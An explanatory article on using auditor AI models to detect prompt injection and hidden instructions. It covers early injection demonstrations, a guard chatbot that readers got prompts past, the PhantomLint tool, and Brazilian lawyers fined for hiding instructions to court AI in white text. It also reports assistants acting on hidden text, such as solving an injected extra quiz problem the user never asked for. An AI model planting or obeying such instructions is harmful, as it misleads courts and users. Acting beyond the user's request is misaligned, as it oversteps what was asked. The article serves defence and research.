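# Using AI to check documents and AI outputs for manipulation, inconsistency and hidden instructions

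## What an auditor model is and why one is wanted

An auditor model is an AI system that inspects a document, or the inputs or outputs of another AI system, and reports problems. The other system, called the working model, does the main task, such as summarising email, ranking job applications or operating a web browser. In most current designs both are large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Sometimes one model fills both roles under different instructions, and sometimes the auditor is a much smaller model with a single purpose.

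An auditor can screen material before the working model reads it and hold back anything that looks like an attack. It can also check the working model's answer before the user sees it. If the working model is an agent (a system that sends messages, spends money or runs programs by itself), the auditor can check each action before the agent carries it out. An auditor that approves or rejects proposed actions is called a critic.

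The evidence available to the auditor depends on its position. Input screening comes earliest, but the auditor has to estimate how a passage will affect a model that has not read it yet. An output check examines the result, but a false summary can look sound to an auditor that does not have the original. A critic misses any harm done through words alone, such as a slanted summary that the user believes.

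Official advice now recommends auditors at more than one of these points. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells developers to put injection filters on an agent's inputs and operators to deploy a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. The agencies say input controls "partially mitigate" the common risks, and they want several overlapping layers of defence.

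The usual argument for using AI for this work is volume. In *AI auditing AI*, a commentary from George Mason University, Alan Shark argues that AI systems have become too complex and too fast for manual oversight, even though nearly every AI policy still requires it. An AI auditor can check millions of outputs and flag problems as they arise. Shark also warns that somebody has to audit the auditor, that two models with similar training data may share blind spots, and that managers may trust a system too much because another AI has passed it. The commentary offers no measurements, and its claim that AI does not "overlook details" is too strong.

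A second reason to use an auditor model, apart from the volume of documents, is that software can read things in a file that are invisible on the page, which even a diligent human checker would miss. People have already exploited this gap in court filings and in papers submitted for peer review.

### One stream of text

Most auditors exist to catch prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its real instructions. The attack works because of how developers build applications on language models.

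In a translation service, the developer writes an instruction ("translate the following into French"), the customer supplies some text, and the software joins the two into one string, the prompt. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the tokens that should follow. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks where the developer's instruction ends and the customer's text begins. If the customer's text also contains an instruction, the model has no reliable way to determine which one has authority.

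In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples of this with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. He asked it to translate text that included an instruction to ignore the task and print a phrase he had chosen. GPT-3 printed the phrase, even when the developer's part of the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022) collected the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form, and poorly written software passes them to the database, which executes them.

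Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the programmer's command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. Most providers have since introduced a "system prompt", a separate field for the developer's instructions, and they train their models to give it priority, but this is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

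In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the application. This can embarrass the operator or expose its confidential instructions, but the attacker needs access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described attacks that don't require this access. It introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions in material the model fetches or receives while working, such as a web page, an email or a code library. The victim is then an innocent user who asked for a summary. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They said the attacks could lead to data theft, fraud, false summaries, and worms that spread from one email assistant to the next.

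Some indirect injections are in plain view. Others are hidden instructions, which software can read but people cannot see. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to the person browsing a page could still steer the Bing Chat sidebar when it read the page. For an auditor, concealment is itself evidence of manipulation, because an honest author rarely has a reason to address software in text that people cannot see.

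### Instructions, contradictions and persuasion

Auditors look for different things under the one heading of "problems", and success at one says little about the others.

An auditor can at least recognise an injected instruction and point to it, because it is a passage in the document addressed to a machine.

To find a contradiction, the auditor has to compare two statements and recognize that they cannot both be true. They may be in the same document, such as a figure in a paper's abstract and a different one in its results, or in separate documents, such as an encyclopedia article and the source it cites. Most contradictions are honest mistakes, so this kind of checking often involves no adversary. It can still expose an attack, because if an injected instruction has made a working model misreport a document, the model's summary will disagree with the document.

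Some manipulation contains no instructions. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that AI agents often choose among software tools by reading a short description of each, and that they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A vendor can therefore sway an agent without issuing a command, and a filter for commands would miss this. The guidance recommends a standard format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language, which prevents the problem without the need to detect it. Researchers have also built models to detect persuasion aimed at people, where advocacy is much harder to distinguish from manipulation.

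### A suspicious model at the door

*Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2022) is an early and explicit proposal for one language model to screen another's prompts. It was published in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and aimed to stop jailbreaking, in which users talk a chatbot out of its safety training. A second, fully separate model would read each prompt first. Its instructions told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for pessimism about AI safety, and warned that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. It then had to answer yes or no to whether the prompt was safe to pass on to ChatGPT. If it answered no, the user received an error message instead.

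Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT itself as the evaluator. It rejected seven of the nine prompts printed in the post, including disguised requests for help with burglary, tax fraud and drug production. It approved the other two, a question about the time of day and a dramatic scene from which the pair had removed every hint of malice. They reported that the method had eliminated jailbreaking in their tests so far. They also gave a 95% probability that somebody would break this exact version within a week, and a 70% probability that variants would still be useful for AI systems short of superintelligence. They were optimistic because an evaluator of this kind should improve as language models do, unlike patches for individual tricks.

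The 95% was well judged. In the comments under Armstrong and Gorman's post, the researcher Beth Barnes shared a prompt that the evaluator approved. Gorman replied that the approval looked correct, because the prompt produced nothing dangerous when given to ChatGPT. Barnes then posted another prompt that the evaluator approved, and this one did produce harmful text from a GPT model. The evaluator also rejected harmless prompts. One reader tried four, including a request to retell *Beowulf* as a sitcom theme song, and it refused them all. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI already seemed to be running a separate moderation model on every prompt, so the proposal was new more for using a general chatbot with written instructions than for adding a second model.

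Some of this was poor design. The evaluator had to give its verdict before its reasons, so the reasoning could not improve the verdict, and Armstrong and Gorman agreed to reverse the order. The more serious problem was that they had built their guard like Goodside's translator, by pasting a stranger's text into the middle of their own instructions. Willison distinguishes jailbreaking, which works against a model's training, from prompt injection, which depends on combining trusted and untrusted text. The proposal was meant to block jailbreaks but gave attackers a new target for injection. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledged this in a later note and suggested retraining the model to treat user text strictly as user text.

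Nearly three months before the proposal, Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, called running a classifier over inputs or outputs "fundamentally flawed". One reason was that the inspected text can also contain instructions for the inspector. Marco Buono had already shown this with a GPT-3 prompt aimed at both the translator and the detector, and the detector reported no injection. Another was false alarms, since a translation service with an injection filter could not translate an article about injection. His main argument was that a defence that usually works is not enough against an attacker. Engineers can accept a part that fails one time in a hundred if the failures are random, but an attacker searches for the failing case and passes it on to others. A programmer can know that a defence against SQL injection is complete, but nobody can know this about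 a defence for a language model.

That argument rules out using an auditor as the only defense for something valuable against a hostile document. It is much weaker against an auditor used as one of several defenses, and Willison conceded in the same essay that 95% protection might be good enough for some applications. How much a given auditor adds has to be measured, and very few measurements existed in 2022.

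### Whether anyone can prevent injection entirely

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, took a position close to Willison's three years later. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate's hidden text tells the model to approve the application. A defence against SQL injection can keep commands and data apart because a database handles them through separate mechanisms, but inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". On this view, detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions and marking out the data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and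 data that the underlying technology lacks.

David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. If the confusion is permanent, the sensible course is to limit what the deputy can do. The post endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use. The post also advises distrusting any vendor of detection products who promises to stop injection. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents.

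There is now a mathematical version of the pessimistic case. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and that the same token gets the same numbers whether it came from the developer or from a stranger. They then ask how well any method could recover the origin of a piece of text from the model's internal representation. With trusted and untrusted text equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

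P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

Instructions and data certainly overlap as raw tokens, because they share a vocabulary. For the deeper layers of a model, where context has changed the numbers representing each token, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of perfection but leaves open how often a good defence would fail, which is what a buyer would most like to know. It does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or structurally block untrusted text from influencing control decisions, nor systems where an external policy engine authorises the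 actions. An ordinary language model serving as auditor is not exempt, because it reads its own instructions and the suspect text in one stream and produces its verdict in the same computation.

### Counting catches and false alarms

If no detector is perfect, a detector's usefulness depends on several rates, four of which recur in the research. Recall is the share of real problems that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. The base rate is the share of all items that contain the problem.

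Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 are manipulated, a base rate of 1%. Its auditor has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The auditor raises 590 alarms, of which 95 are genuine, so its precision is about 16%. Most of the alarms are false because innocent documents outnumber manipulated ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false-positive rate flags many innocent documents. If only 10 of the 10,000 documents were manipulated, the same detector's precision would fall to about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% in the original example would raise precision to about 66%.

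Whether 16% is tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged documents. If a person reads them, the auditor has cut the number to review from 10,000 to 590 while keeping nearly all the manipulated ones. If the system rejects them automatically, it penalizes 495 people for manipulation they did not commit.

Both of the detector's rates also depend on the test material. A false-positive rate measured on everyday text can greatly understate the rate on text that resembles an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested working models that developers had trained to resist injection, giving them pairs of harmless exam questions in a single prompt. On one general-knowledge test, a Llama 3 model with this training refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. The version without the training refused 4%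 of the second questions. The training examples had tended to put attacks near the end of a prompt, and the model had apparently learned to treat that position as a sign of an attack. Llama 3 is an old model, but any detector that learns from examples can pick up a similar shortcut.

Recall is even less reliable, because an attacker can try again. If an auditor had 95% recall and each attempt were independent, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one past it. At 99% recall, it would take 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who learns why one failed can improve the next. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and recall measured on a fixed set of old attacks can badly overstate how well an auditor will detect adaptive ones.

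## PhantomLint: comparing what a person sees with what software reads

Rewording an attack can get it past a detector that looks for familiar phrases, but the rewording does not change whether a reader can see it. A checker can test visibility directly by comparing the text stored in a file with the page as it appears on screen.

### Two versions of one file

A PDF is largely a list of drawing commands, each placing shapes from a particular font at a particular position. A viewer follows these commands to display the page. A text extractor reads the character codes in the same commands, looks up the letters they stand for and outputs plain text, usually without drawing anything. As Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, the PDF standard does not require the two results to agree. The separation has legitimate uses, such as letting people search a document,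 copy from it or listen to it through a screen reader. For example, a searchable scan is a photograph of a page with invisible text behind it.

Web pages have a similar gap because the words are in the page's code, while separate styling rules determine how the browser shows them. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from human visitors. The text extractors Saxton tried ignored the styling and returned three of the five hidden instructions as ordinary page text.

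Applications built on language models mostly read the text extracted from a document, because extraction is cheap. For Office documents, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the pages as images and giving those to a model.

An author can hide text by changing its colour, size or position, covering it, turning off its display, or using a font that draws shapes unrelated to the stored letters. People keep finding new variants, so a checker that looks only for the old ones will become less effective.

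### How PhantomLint works

Murray (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, introduced the open-source tool PhantomLint in a paper of the same name, posted that August. The tool checks PDFs and web pages, and reports a passage only if it resembles an instruction to a language model and does not appear on the rendered page. This test does not depend on how the author hid the text.

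PhantomLint first splits the document into small blocks of text and records where each one sits, using fixed rules and standard software libraries. With a PDF, it also widens the page boundaries and switches on any layers the author has turned off, so that it doesn't miss text outside the original page or in those layers.

PhantomLint then looks for passages that resemble instructions. It slides a window along the text and uses a small learned model to turn each stretch into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar numbers. It uses these numbers to compare each stretch with ten stock phrases, most of them typical of attempts to win a good review or a job recommendation. Users can use a different detector, but Murray found the phrase comparison more accurate than the available alternative.

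PhantomLint tests visibility only for blocks that contain a suspicious passage. It renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block as an image, then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text. Current versions of the OCR program, Tesseract, also use a learned model. Tesseract can sometimes read text too faint for a person to notice, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

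A fixed rule produces the verdict. If S is the suspicious wording in a block, T the block's stored words and V the words that OCR recognised, the tool reports

S ∩ (T − V)

which is the suspicious wording that OCR could not find on the page. If nothing is left, the block passes. The area has to be small because a paper might quote an instruction openly in one paragraph and hide a copy in another. A comparison with the whole page would find the visible copy and pass the hidden one.

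PhantomLint never asks a language model to judge the document. Of its two learned components, the phrase comparison outputs numbers and the OCR outputs characters, so neither can follow an instruction to approve the file. The chatbot that Armstrong and Gorman used to guard ChatGPT lacked this protection. An attacker can still try to evade PhantomLint's phrase comparison or confuse its OCR.

### The evaluation

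Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Files made for the test, each with a hidden prompt | 26 | 26 |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with a prompt in plain view | 6 | 0 |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 |

All three ICML flags were false alarms caused by OCR errors. Two involved a few words next to non-English letters, and the third involved a long passage in very small print. Three out of 3,257 is a false-positive rate of about 0.092%, or roughly 9 false alarms per 10,000 submissions without hidden prompts. Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 per 10,000. A person could still check 27 alarms by hand. If 100 of 10,000 submissions contained hidden prompts and the tool caught them all,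 about 92% of its alarms would be genuine at the measured rate. If only 10 did, about half would be genuine.

The perfect recall result deserves less confidence. Murray began with 17 preprints that another researcher had already reported, then found more documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden prompts. Several of these are close to the ten phrases PhantomLint looks for, so the search favoured documents the tool would catch. The standard for success was also lenient, since the tool only had to flag part of the hidden prompt.

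Murray chose the ICML papers because the conference organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted work, yet PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray inspected the three papers PhantomLint flagged but reports no separate check of the other 3,254.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 MacBook Pro, and 44 seconds per document on the 119 real documents, many of them short CVs. At 68 seconds each, one laptop would need almost eight days to check 10,000 papers. A conference could split the work among several machines, but a chatbot user would not wait a minute for each attachment.

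### Why the tool needs both tests

Suppose two papers are identical except that one visibly prints a sentence addressed to an AI reviewer, as an example, and the other hides the same sentence. Extraction turns both into the same plain text, so a detector that receives only the text has to classify them the same way. It will either flag the honest paper or miss the hidden instruction, and a better model would not help. Murray's own paper, for example, openly quotes many such prompts.

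In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) make the related complaint that many systems convert a PDF to plain text before any filter inspects it, which discards the evidence that text was hidden. In their test, a classifier that reads only text caught just 25% of 973 hidden instructions. Detectors they trained on file structure alone also did poorly. A detector they trained on both structure and text caught 971, but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4%). All the files were synthetic one-page documents, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn against assuming similar results on real ones.

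Flagging all hidden text, regardless of its content, would produce far too many alarms because ordinary files contain it too. Li examined 2,229 real Office files from government and open-data collections. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents, hidden sheets in 6% of the spreadsheets, and speaker notes, which the audience does not see, in 71% of the presentations.

A structural scanner that Liu and Ming built has a similar problem. It checks a PDF for known causes of mismatch without drawing the page, and takes under 0.3 seconds. It gave high-confidence warnings about fonts for 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these by hand and found that all were harmless, mostly by-products of academic typesetting software. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine further, not to block files.

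### What gets past the comparison

PhantomLint deliberately does not flag instructions that a person can see. That is appropriate for a paper about prompt injection, but it means the tool misses a web page that openly tells visiting assistants to misbehave, as one of Saxton's six instructions did. It can also miss a hidden prompt that does not resemble its stock phrases, and the ten default phrases are all in English.

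Hidden text can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. Li hid a false claim, such as a security certification the company did not hold, in a report and gave it to eight AI products as they stood in October 2026. In 52 of 80 trials, the product repeated the claim without noting anything odd. PhantomLint's first filter would be unlikely to stop such a claim, because it is an ordinary statement.

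Some mismatches involve no hidden text. A spreadsheet may store a figure in full and display it in thousands, so that a person and a model read different amounts. An extractor may also put visible words in the wrong order and change their meaning. PhantomLint would miss this error because it ignores word order. It also checks only for stored words missing from the page, so it would not detect that an extractor had dropped a visible footnote.

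Li repairs the model's input with a tool called Prism. It uses an Office file's formatting rules to work out what text a person would see, and passes only that text to the model. Most of this work takes about half a millisecond per document, but harder cases need a slower check that draws the page.

An application can also avoid the problem by always giving the model images of the pages. Liu and Ming tested Gemini 3's web chat with 25 kinds of mismatch between displayed and extracted text. None of them fooled it in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 did at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched to extracted text for long files without notifying the user.

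### Leaving it to the working model

Letting the working model detect hidden text itself would be simpler. A model that receives only extracted text has no advantage over a text-only detector, but some assistants can open the file with other tools and look at the page. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that when lawyers tried hidden text on several AI models, some quickly flagged it and others did not.

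Li's results are similarly uneven. The table shows in how many of ten trials each product repeated the hidden false claim without comment.

| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini: 10 | Antigravity: 0 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 0 | Codex: 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude: 10 | Claude Code: 2 |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot: 10 | Copilot CLI: 10 |

The chat assistants and the coding agents had somewhat different tasks, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI's two products behaved in opposite ways, and so did Google's two. The software that prepares the document probably matters at least as much as the model. Liu and Ming found the same when they tested three Anthropic models of different ability, which were all exposed to the same 15 of the 25 mismatches.

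A model may also notice hidden text and act on it anyway. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked Claude and Codex for a complete worked answer sheet to an algebra quiz. Two versions of the quiz looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also contained text that only software could read, including a sixth problem (an ordinary quadratic equation), a question about which AI system was solving the quiz, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Each assistant received each version in a fresh session, with no warning about hidden text.

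With the clean version, both assistants solved only what was on the page. With the altered version, neither carried out the signing request or reproduced the line from the film, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity. But both solved the sixth problem. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote on its sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, and acknowledged that the sixth problem was not part of the visible quiz before solving it.

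Both assistants rejected the hidden text that looked like an attack but accepted the extra problem, which looked like schoolwork. Solving it and saying where it came from is a defensible way to treat a teacher who will read the note, but Howard is concerned that the document enlarged the task without the user's permission. He ran each condition only once per assistant, so the experiment doesn't give a failure rate. The word "complete" in the request may also have encouraged both assistants to include the problem.

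A model can give useful warnings while it works, but it can't be relied on to leave out what it has warned about. A teacher could delete the sixth answer, but if the answer sheet went straight into another program, the warning might never reach a person. A separate check before the assistant started work could have held the file until the teacher decided what to do with it. PhantomLint might have flagged this file for the notes to AI solvers, but probably not for the sixth problem, since a quadratic equation looks nothing like the phrases on PhantomLint's list.

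## Hidden commands in Brazilian court filings

A court filing is untrusted content because it is written by someone with a stake in the outcome, and the court has to read it. Brazilian courts now use language models for some of that reading. Lawyers have responded by hiding instructions for the models in petitions, and judges have been fining them for it since May 2026.

The labour courts use a tool called Galileu. The Regional Labour Court of the 4th Region, in the state of Rio Grande do Sul, developed it, and the Superior Council of Labour Justice then extended it to labour courts elsewhere in the country. Galileu is a generative AI system used mainly to process petitions, replies and exhibits for court staff, but it also checks them for hidden instructions.

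### The Parauapebas petition

On 12 May 2026 Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, of the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas in the northern state of Pará, ruled on an ordinary employment claim. A worker said he had worked off the books for three years and asked for R$842,500.87 in overtime, hazard pay and other entitlements. The defendant never replied or came to the hearing, and the worker won part of his claim.

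The petition also contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to contest the petition only superficially and leave its exhibits unchallenged. In Brazilian procedure, the defendant contests the petition, so the literal wording applied more to AI used by the defendant than to AI used by the court. The judge concluded that the instruction was aimed at both. The defendant never replied, so the instruction could not have weakened a reply.

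The judge fined the two lawyers who had signed the petition 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), payable to the federal government. He also reported them to the state bar and to the regional court's disciplinary office. Sagin explains the legal basis for the fine in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for Mato Grosso's bar association, whose AI commission he chairs. Article 5 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires good faith from everyone involved in a case, and article 77 allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an act against the dignity of justice. The judge held that the lawyers committed the offence by filing the document, whether or not any AI system acted on it.

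Fining the lawyers directly was the more contentious step. Article 77 normally leaves their discipline to the bar, so that judges cannot punish them for arguing too hard. The judge reasoned that sabotaging the court's software is not advocacy and falls outside that protection. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino (2026), in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, accept this reasoning in the Parauapebas case but worry that judges could start to reclassify any misconduct by a lawyer as something other than advocacy. They also cite three scholars, Nunes, Pereira and Chalfun, who reject direct fines even in this case. All of them agree that Brazilian law has no specific rule on hidden instructions, which leaves each judge to improvise from general clauses about good faith.

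### Who found the text

Accounts conflict on how the hidden passage was discovered. In a statement reproduced in English in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), the 4th Region court said that its own tool, Galileu, detected the passage while processing the petition and alerted the user. Zeller, who worked from a machine translation of the ruling, also writes in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* that the system identified the text.

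Other accounts credit people with finding the hidden sentence. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that a court clerk exposed it by changing the font colour. Sagin credits the court, which he says noticed formal anomalies in the document. In *Brazilian Lawyers Fined R$84,000 for Prompt Injection in Court*, the blogger Cor E writes that the judge caught it manually and presents this as the worrying part of the story.

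The ruling leaves unclear who or what found the hidden text. As Ramos Neto and colleagues describe it, the text "was identified" while the court was processing the petition through Galileu, so a judge probably did not spot it unaided. Most likely, the tool alerted staff that the page contained hidden words, and the clerk then changed the font colour to see them. However, the clearest evidence for the alert comes from the tool's developer, which has an interest in taking credit for the discovery.

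People sometimes find hidden text by eye. In a Connecticut case in August 2026, odd white space revealed it. Letters in the background colour still take up room, so enough of them leave a gap that a careful reader may wonder about. But the reader has to look at the page itself, and fewer people will do that in a court that relies on AI summaries.

### An alert without a verdict

Galileu showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details and excluded the inserted text from its own processing. It did not characterise the lawyers' conduct or propose a next step. According to the developer's statement, the judge then examined the passage himself before deciding what to do.

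The statement doesn't describe how Galileu detects hidden commands. The developer's technology secretary, Natacha Moraes de Oliveira, said only that controlling such attacks "is not so trivial" and takes specialised techniques. Galileu may compare the visible text with the extracted text, as PhantomLint does, search for suspicious phrases, or use a language model. These methods would fail in different ways, so one success against white text is little evidence of how well the tool would handle subtler attacks.

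The restraint contrasts with advice that judges in Minas Gerais had received a week earlier. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from the state judiciary's intelligence centre (CIJMG), offers them a defensive prompt to use with their AI tools. The prompt tells the model to ignore commands in the case file and to report any it finds, along with the names and taxpayer numbers of the party and the lawyer. The model must then add a section to the draft ruling that imposes the maximum fine on the party and refers the matter to the bar and to criminal prosecutors.

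With this prompt template, a false alarm would give the judge a drafted punishment. The template is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the note, in which the centre tells judges never to let an AI tool weigh facts or decide the merits. The centre adds that a judge must warn the party before imposing this kind of fine, and suggests first asking whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, but the template omits both steps.

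False alarms are a real possibility because petitions consist largely of requests. One of the centre's own examples of a hidden command asks for free legal aid and an urgent order, which lawyers request openly every day. The command is illegitimate because its author addressed it to a machine and hid it. A model that receives only extracted text cannot detect that the command was hidden. The template also requires the model to report whether it obeyed the command, but that report is unreliable if the injection has just taken over the model.

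The centre's longer-term suggestions are better. It asked the state court's AI committee to consider filters that strip hidden text from documents, and "auditor AIs" that check the working model's results for signs of manipulation, bias or invented content.

### Preparing the file before the model reads it

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most Brazilian courts, approved national guidance on 9 June 2026, four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) distinguishes attacks that try to make the system leak something, such as a password or sealed information, from attacks that try to change its behaviour, for example by making it favour one side's argument. Output filters work reasonably well against leaks, because a programmer can define the forbidden material in advance. They are much weaker against changed behaviour,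 so the council wants protection to begin when the system first takes in a document.

The council recommends separating the text a person would ordinarily see in each filing from text that looks suspect. Suspect material includes tiny or low-contrast type, hidden layers, unusual metadata and words outside the visible page. The working model should base its summaries, searches and drafts mainly on the visible text. To separate the two, the extraction software has to keep details it would usually discard, such as the size, colour and position of the type.

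Sagin reports that in 2025 the state court of Rondônia recommended converting documents to plain text as a defence against hidden instructions. He also describes Codex, a national repository that held about 3.6 billion court documents in plain text by 2023, and argues that a future audit of it would easily find hidden instructions. An audit could find the words, but the plain text would not show whether the author had hidden them.

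The council wants software to preserve suspect text rather than delete it silently, because the text may be evidence. The system should keep the passage away from the model and record the document, the page and the technical reason for separating it. When a court's AI system detects a hidden instruction, the council suggests that the court certify this in the case record, so that the judge and both parties know. The entry could state what the system found and when, what it did with the text and which version of the model was running. The judge still decides on any penalty, as at Parauapebas.

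A filter that strips hidden text would protect the model just as well, but it would destroy the evidence of the attempt. The other party would never learn of it, and the lawyer could try again without penalty.

The preparation should preferably happen in a layer or system independent of the generating model. That layer would extract and classify the text, set aside anything suspect and pass on the rest in a standard form. Like PhantomLint, it can do much of this work without a language model that an instruction could manipulate. The council also wants the remaining text labelled as untrusted data, because a visible instruction would pass the visibility test.

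The council also recommends using fixed rules to check the model's answer. These rules can look for leaked material and flag wording that doesn't belong in the tool's output, such as a phrase in a summary that announces a judgment or grants an order. The council recommends set formats too, because injected instructions can more easily influence a free-form answer without leaving a trace. A summarising tool would fill in fields for the main facts, requests, legal grounds, disputed points and similar items, preferably with a page reference for each.

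This is guidance, and the council expects courts to adopt it in stages. The first tier contains human supervision, logs and basic output controls. Safe extraction and the separation of suspect text come only in the second tier, even though the council calls document intake critical. The council says that doing everything at once would strain budgets and could lead courts to comply only on paper. That is a fair worry, but a court that stops at the first tier will have output filters that the council considers insufficient.

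### The impartial-looking summary

The council considers output filters insufficient because a summary may look formally impartial and still be contaminated by a hidden instruction. Any auditor that checks only a working model's output could miss such contamination.

Suppose a defendant's reply makes five arguments, and an instruction hidden in the claimant's petition leads the court's tool to omit the best one from its summary. The summary could still describe the other four accurately and in neutral language, with correct page references and no forbidden phrases. An auditor or judge reading only the summary would find nothing to object to.

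A checker can follow each page reference back to the case file and see whether the file supports the claim, which should expose anything the model invented. Page references help less with omissions, because an omitted argument has no reference to follow. To find one, the checker has to read the case file and look for what the summary lacks, which is close to writing a second summary. Undue emphasis is even harder to detect, since two honest clerks might give the same argument different amounts of space. The CNJ hopes that tying answers to evidence will help people and software notice omissions, slanted emphasis and unsupported conclusions, but acknowledges that this does not remove the risk.

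A checker that returns to the original file also reads the hidden instruction, and if the checker is a language model, the two models may agree on the same distorted account. A language model checker should therefore receive only the visible text, so output checking depends on the preparation layer having removed the hidden text.

The judge is the remaining safeguard. Resolution 615, which the council issued in 2025, allows AI only as an aid and makes the judge responsible for critically reviewing its output. Ramos Neto and colleagues therefore argue that if a hidden instruction affects a decision, that alone proves the court did not carry out the required review. They consider these undetected cases more serious than detected ones because the court is at fault as well as the lawyer.

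They are right about how serious this is, but it does not prove what they claim. A judge could read a contaminated summary carefully, check every reference in it and still not notice a missing argument. Only a judge who reads the full filings is well placed to catch that, and courts use summarising tools partly to avoid that reading. The council takes the more modest view that human review is necessary but not sufficient, and warns that without logs, sources and marked passages, review can become a formality in a busy court.

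Ramos Neto and colleagues argue more persuasively that litigants generally do not know which AI system a court is using, at what stage or under what instructions. A party harmed by a distorted summary would therefore struggle to notice the distortion, or to prove anything if it did.

### More cases, and a count

Other cases soon followed. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026), published by BBC News Brasil on 9 June 2026, described incidents in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba. Ten days later, PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reported that a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, had imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer for hidden commands in a petition.

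Galileu also detected a hidden prompt in a document from a lawyer in Salvador, Bahia, according to *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), a July entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The regional labour court fined the lawyer, and further investigation followed. An AI system wrote the entry's short summary, so the summary is weak evidence for any detail, but it suggests that the detection at Parauapebas was not an isolated case.

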